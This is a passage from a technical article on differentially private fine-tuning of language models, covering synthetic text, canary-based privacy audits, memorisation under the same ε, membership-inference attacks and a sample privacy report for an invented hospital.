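| Synthetic, ε = 0.5 | 52.2 |
| No training, always the most common answer | 52.5 |

At ε = 4, the synthetic text kept 46% of the advantage that real summaries had over always guessing the most common answer. Synthetic text without DP kept 76%, so almost half of the loss came from replacing real text with synthetic text and the rest from adding DP. DP harmed the text itself more than the scores, reducing its measured resemblance to the real text to almost nothing on most of the nine datasets.

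Five thousand documents is a small dataset for DP-SGD, and a larger one should give better text. On small datasets, AUG-PE often did better than DP-SGD. Like the synthetic-text step in DP-SelFT, it takes a noisy vote on candidate texts, but it then has a language model rewrite the winners and repeats the vote. It needs no training and no access to weights. On patients' posts about drug side effects at ε = 4, it scored 61.3%, against 43.1% for the DP-SGD generator. However, Sun and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of those posts were already in public web data of the kind used for pretraining.

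Synthetic text is not always safer to release either. On the same posts, a classifier trained on DP synthetic text was easier to attack than one trained on the real posts with DP-SGD at the same ε.

A DP-SGD generator has to train on the raw private text, which some data owners will not allow. *DP-RFT* (2026) instead rewards a generator for texts that win noisy votes from the private examples, and reports closing the gap between AUG-PE-style methods and DP fine-tuning. For teams that want only a small model, *DP-OPD* (2026) skips the synthetic text and applies DP-SGD directly to a student that learns from a larger teacher.

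The hospital gains little from a generator, because it needs one classifier and can train that directly. Synthetic emails make sense for the company if it wants to fine-tune a closed model or give test data to outside developers. If it only wants a drafting model that it can run itself, the extra step of generating emails is likely to make the replies worse.

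## Testing a trained model against its stated guarantee

The ε that a hospital states for its model comes from a proof about an algorithm, and the program that trained the model may not match that algorithm. A developer may have clipped gradients per group of examples instead of per example, or shuffled the data when ε was calculated for random sampling. *UniAud* (2025), a paper on testing private training, notes that a flaw in the sampling, clipping or noise can raise the real privacy risk.

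Even when the code is correct, the proven ε is only an upper limit on privacy loss. The proof covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees every training step, so the released model may leak far less.

In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the model and converts the attack's success rate into a lower bound on ε. If that bound is higher than the stated ε, the code or the proof is wrong. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2022 that a published private-training program did not meet its stated guarantee, and a case study in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also detected flawed implementations this way.

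### From attack results to a bound on ε

DP limits an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at any given false-positive rate (FPR). Solving that limit for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies the record as a member for 300 models in the first group and 20 in the second. The TPR is 30%, the FPR is 2%, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives ln 15, or about 2.7.

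Those rates could be off by chance, so the auditor should use the low end of the plausible range for the TPR and the high end for the FPR. Standard confidence limits put the TPR at 27.2% or more and the FPR at 3.1% or less, so the auditor can claim ε ≥ 2.2 with 95% confidence. With the same rates but only 100 models in each group, the auditor could claim only ε ≥ 1.1. The auditor also has to fix the attack's threshold in advance, because picking the best-looking threshold afterwards inflates the result.

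The number of models also limits what an audit can find. Even a perfect attack on these 2,000 models would prove only ε ≥ 5.6, so an audit of this size could not disprove a stated ε of 8, even if the program had added no noise.

### Auditing from a single training run

Nobody will fine-tune 2,000 large language models to check one. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many models with many canaries in one model:

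1. Prepare m canaries and toss a fair coin for each. Add the canary to the training data if the coin lands heads.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses this simple score because stronger attacks need extra models for comparison, which would defeat the purpose of a single run.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
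5. Count the correct guesses.

If training satisfies DP with budget ε, and δ is negligible, the number of correct guesses should be no higher than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Suppose 80 of 100 guesses are correct. The simple estimate of ε is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that the probability of a correct guess is at least 72%, which gives a lower bound on ε of just under 1.

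Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of 4. With access to the weights at every training step, they found that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

A weakness of the method is that all the canaries share one model. *UniAud* reports that single-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows, and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* identifies conditions under which they are infeasible.

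### Better canaries

The result of an audit depends heavily on the canaries. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) built each canary from a prefix and a secret, usually a single token. Earlier audits used random tokens as secrets. Panda and colleagues also tried pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, and new tokens that they added to the vocabulary and used nowhere else. A model has never learned to predict a new token, so even a little training on it is easy to detect.

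The table shows the lower bounds on ε, at 95% confidence, for GPT-2 models with a proven ε of 4. The auditor could see only the probabilities that the final model assigned to text.

| Training | New token | Unlikely pair | Random token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant sentences, LoRA | 1.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Restaurant sentences, all weights | 1.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Persona-Chat, LoRA | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
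| Persona-Chat, all weights | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.05 |

An auditor who used only random tokens would have concluded that these models leaked almost nothing. The better canaries worked when the model was trained on each one about 100 times, but the measured bound fell to zero when it was trained on each only about once, or when training and scoring covered the whole canary instead of just the secret. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) took a similar approach with Gemma 2, using tokens that were in the model's vocabulary but not in the fine-tuning data.

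These audits had little chance of exposing an error, because Panda and colleagues made only 100 guesses per audit. Even if all 100 had been correct, the lower bound on ε would have been 2.99 at 99% confidence, still below the stated ε of 4. Contradicting an ε of 4 at 95% confidence takes at least 166 guesses, all correct, and contradicting an ε of 8 takes about 8,900.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemma 3 to write the canaries. They asked it for an internal email from an energy company and raised the sampling temperature, which made the wording increasingly strange. The canaries contain no private data, so staff can read them freely and repeat them in the training data to test how well the training protects a secret that occurs many times.

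Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the Enron emails without DP. Their high-temperature canaries were easier to detect than five older types of canary. The best temperature depended on how much the fine-tuning could change the model. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter version, the smallest LoRA adapters memorised fairly ordinary text best, while larger ones memorised stranger text best.

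The test with DP is little guide to leakage at realistic budgets, because it used a noise multiplier of only 0.004. The measure of leakage, μ, is the distance between the two bell curves an attacker must tell apart. It was 1.13 for Google's earlier keyboard model. In this test, the proven limit on μ was about 13,000, which is no protection. The measured value exceeded 1.35 only with the new canaries, so the older ones would have made this nearly noiseless training look acceptable. At 1.35, an attack can find 75% of the members while wrongly flagging 25% of the non-members.

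They also audited synthetic text, again without DP. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those, and tested the second model for the original canaries. The canaries were much harder to detect this way than with access to the first model's weights, but the attack still worked and recovered the endings of some canaries.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises canary images, which raised the measured bounds at larger privacy budgets but not consistently at ε = 1. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi, 2025) audits models that are already trained, using random strings that happen to be in the training text, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web links. The auditor can generate any number of similar strings that were not in the data and compare the two groups.

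### Reading the gap

If an audit measures a bound of 1.24 under a proven limit of 4, the true ε may lie anywhere between them. The attack may be too weak, as the random tokens were. An attack that uses only the final model may miss much of the leakage the proof allows for, and the model and data may be far from the worst case. The allowance for sampling error also always lowers the measured bound. An audit cannot show which of these reasons explains the gap, so a hospital should never publish the measured bound in place of the proven one.

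### The same ε, different memorisation

Two teams can fine-tune the same model on the same data with the same stated (ε, δ) and still release models that memorise very different amounts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Empirical Privacy Variance* for values of ε from 1 to 16. They changed only the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and recalculated the noise each time to keep the privacy budget fixed.

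Researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails and looked for secrets such as phone numbers in the models' output. Their main score was the length of a secret divided by the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce it. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 models on TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors, and counted how often the model named an author's genre correctly. To exclude models that had learned nothing, they kept only those that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement over the pretrained model.

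At ε = 8, on a version of TOFU expanded to four times its size by paraphrasing, some 7-billion-parameter models named the genre more than 80% of the time, while others revealed little about it. The settings affected this result much more than the random seed did. The spread between models grew with model size, dataset size, the number of times a secret appeared, and ε. It was also wider with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

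All three settings increased memorisation. In a statistical fit to the Enron results, doubling the learning rate raised the score about four times as much as doubling the batch size, and doubling the number of steps raised it about three times as much. Hu and colleagues turned this into three rules for predicting which of two models with the same ε will memorise less:

- If no setting is higher and at least one is lower, choose the model with the lower settings.
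- If the learning rate and the total number of examples processed are the same, choose larger batches and fewer steps.
- If the learning rate multiplied by the number of examples processed is the same, choose the lower learning rate and more processing.

The rules predicted the better model far more often than chance, including at budgets that Hu and colleagues had not used to derive them. But larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training are also the usual ways to make a private model more accurate, so a team that tunes only for accuracy at a fixed ε may be choosing a model that memorises more.

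### Why this does not contradict the guarantee

The guarantee limits how much each training procedure can leak. A model may leak much of what the limit allows or almost nothing, so two procedures with the same limit can leak different amounts.

The guarantee covered single examples, but a phone number in an email signature can appear in many emails, and paraphrasing adds more examples about the same author. Only the weaker group guarantee therefore applies to these secrets.

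Two procedures can also have the same ε at one value of δ but different ε at every other value. Hu and colleagues simulated three runs that all satisfied ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The longer runs had lower ε at smaller values of δ and higher ε at larger ones. It is not yet clear how much of the difference in memorisation this explains.

Shuffling may explain some of it. Hu and colleagues shuffled the data but calculated the noise as if they had sampled the data at random. The resulting error can depend on the batch size, so models with the same nominal ε may have had different real values.

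They also checked whether an audit would show which models memorised more. Using the canaries of Panda and colleagues, they found almost no relationship between the audited ε and the memorisation of real secrets (correlation −0.13). The audited ε mostly tracked how well the model had learned its task. A team should therefore plant canaries to check the code and also try to extract realistic secrets to see what users might encounter.

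The practical advice for choosing settings is to decide on the lowest accuracy the project can accept and then apply the three rules. In tests by Hu and colleagues, this consistently led to less memorisation than picking the most accurate model. A team can do this before touching the private data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. A regulator cannot test one model at ε = 8 and assume that every other model at ε = 8, or even at ε = 4, will memorise as little.

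### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

Membership inference usually works very well against ordinary fine-tuning and poorly against private fine-tuning, even when the privacy budget gives only a weak formal guarantee. The table lists attack scores, where 0.5 again means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Attack and model | No DP | Larger ε | Small ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kunwar and Gupta, GPT-2 with LoRA | 0.95 | 0.58 (ε = 5) | 0.52 (ε = 0.5) |
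| Kunwar and Gupta, GPT-2 with tensor-train LoRA | 0.89 | 0.52 (ε = 5) | 0.51 (ε = 0.5) |
| Marek and colleagues, LoRA, attacker has the base model | 0.94 | 0.52 (ε = 8) | 0.51 (ε = 0.1) |
| Marek and colleagues, LoRA, attacker has similar private data | 1.00 | 0.71 (ε = 8) | 0.52 (ε = 0.1) |

Kunwar and Gupta's rows are for Enron emails. Marek and colleagues' rows are averages over four datasets that resemble or overlap with the model's pretraining data. In the last row, the attacker trained a comparison model in the same way on other texts from the same source. This comparison made a large difference at ε = 8, so low scores from a simpler attack are weak evidence of safety.

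Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, found a similar drop with GPT-2 XL. Their attack on a model with all its weights trained scored 0.98 without DP and about 0.58 with it. Tightening the privacy budget further made little difference. They suggest that current attacks may be too weak to detect the differences between private models.

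To test extraction, Du and colleagues planted about 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code, making up 0.25% of the training examples. Without DP, models trained with LoRA or on all weights could write out the code. Even at ε = 50, DP sharply reduced how strongly the models favoured the code over other candidates. This reduction does not follow from the formal guarantee, because an ε of 50 for one copy gives no meaningful guarantee for 90. Clipping and noise evidently hinder memorisation in practice, but nobody has proved that a better attack would fail.

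Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection, but they base this partly on implausibly high attack scores at a stated ε of 0.1. A simple check would be to run the same attack on a model trained on neither the member nor the non-member texts. A score clearly above 0.5 would mean the test is faulty.

### Vote counts in PATE

PATE keeps the teachers' vote counts secret, but Jiaqi Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who submits the same input many times can work out the counts from how often each answer wins.

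An attacker who repeats a query can use PATE's noise to estimate the teachers' vote counts. Suppose 250 teachers split 130 to 120 between two answers, and each count receives fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 40 every time the query is run. The leading answer then wins about 57% of the time. After 1,000 repetitions, the attacker can calculate from that percentage that the gap is about ten votes, with a standard error of a little over two. Without noise, the leading answer would win every time, and the attacker would learn nothing about the size of the gap.

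This is compatible with DP, which protects each record's contribution, not the overall result of the vote. Anna's record can change one teacher's vote, which moves the gap by at most two, less than the attacker's standard error. The 1,000 answers also use much of the privacy budget, about ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ in the worst case.

The counts can still be sensitive. A close vote may show that an input is unusual for the teachers, perhaps because it concerns a patient from a group that is rare in their data. A service that answers outside queries can reuse its stored answer when an input is repeated, although slightly reworded inputs may get around this. A team that labels each public text once and releases only the student avoids repeated queries to the teachers.

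### What a published claim must state

Mivule proposes that developers release a model with an audit report listing ε, δ, the success of a membership attack and the model's usefulness. Another team would need more than these figures to judge the privacy claim, because the same ε can refer to protection for a single note or for a patient, and can be calculated for training batches chosen by random sampling or by shuffling.

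The example below is for an invented hospital with 50,000 patients that fine-tuned an open model with DP-SGD.

| Item | The hospital's statement |
| --- | --- |
| Unit of privacy | One patient, with at most ten notes used per training step |
| Neighbouring datasets | Differ by adding or removing one patient |
| Budget | ε = 3.0, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Accountant | Rényi, for a noise multiplier of 1.11 and 500 steps |
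| Sampling | Poisson, with each patient drawn with probability 2% at each step |
| Tuning | All settings chosen on published case reports, followed by one run on the private notes |
| Pretraining data | Web text, used without DP and not covered by the guarantee |
| Audit | 1,000 invented patients, each included with probability 50%. Of 200 guesses, 130 were right, so ε is at least about 0.35 with 95% confidence |

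A hospital that used PATE would report the number of teachers, the noise in each vote, and the numbers of checks and answers instead of the noise and sampling details. It would also say whether ε is the worst-case figure or depends on the votes and, if it depends on the votes, how the hospital sanitised it.

The pretraining entry matters in practice. Marek and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model could often still reproduce more than 460 passages of its pretraining data after private fine-tuning.

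The canaries in the example are whole invented patients because the guarantee covers whole patients. If all 200 guesses had been right, the lower bound on ε would have been about 4, so the audit could have shown that the stated ε of 3 was wrong. If 198 had been right, the bound would have been about 3.4, and the hospital should have withheld the model and looked for the error.
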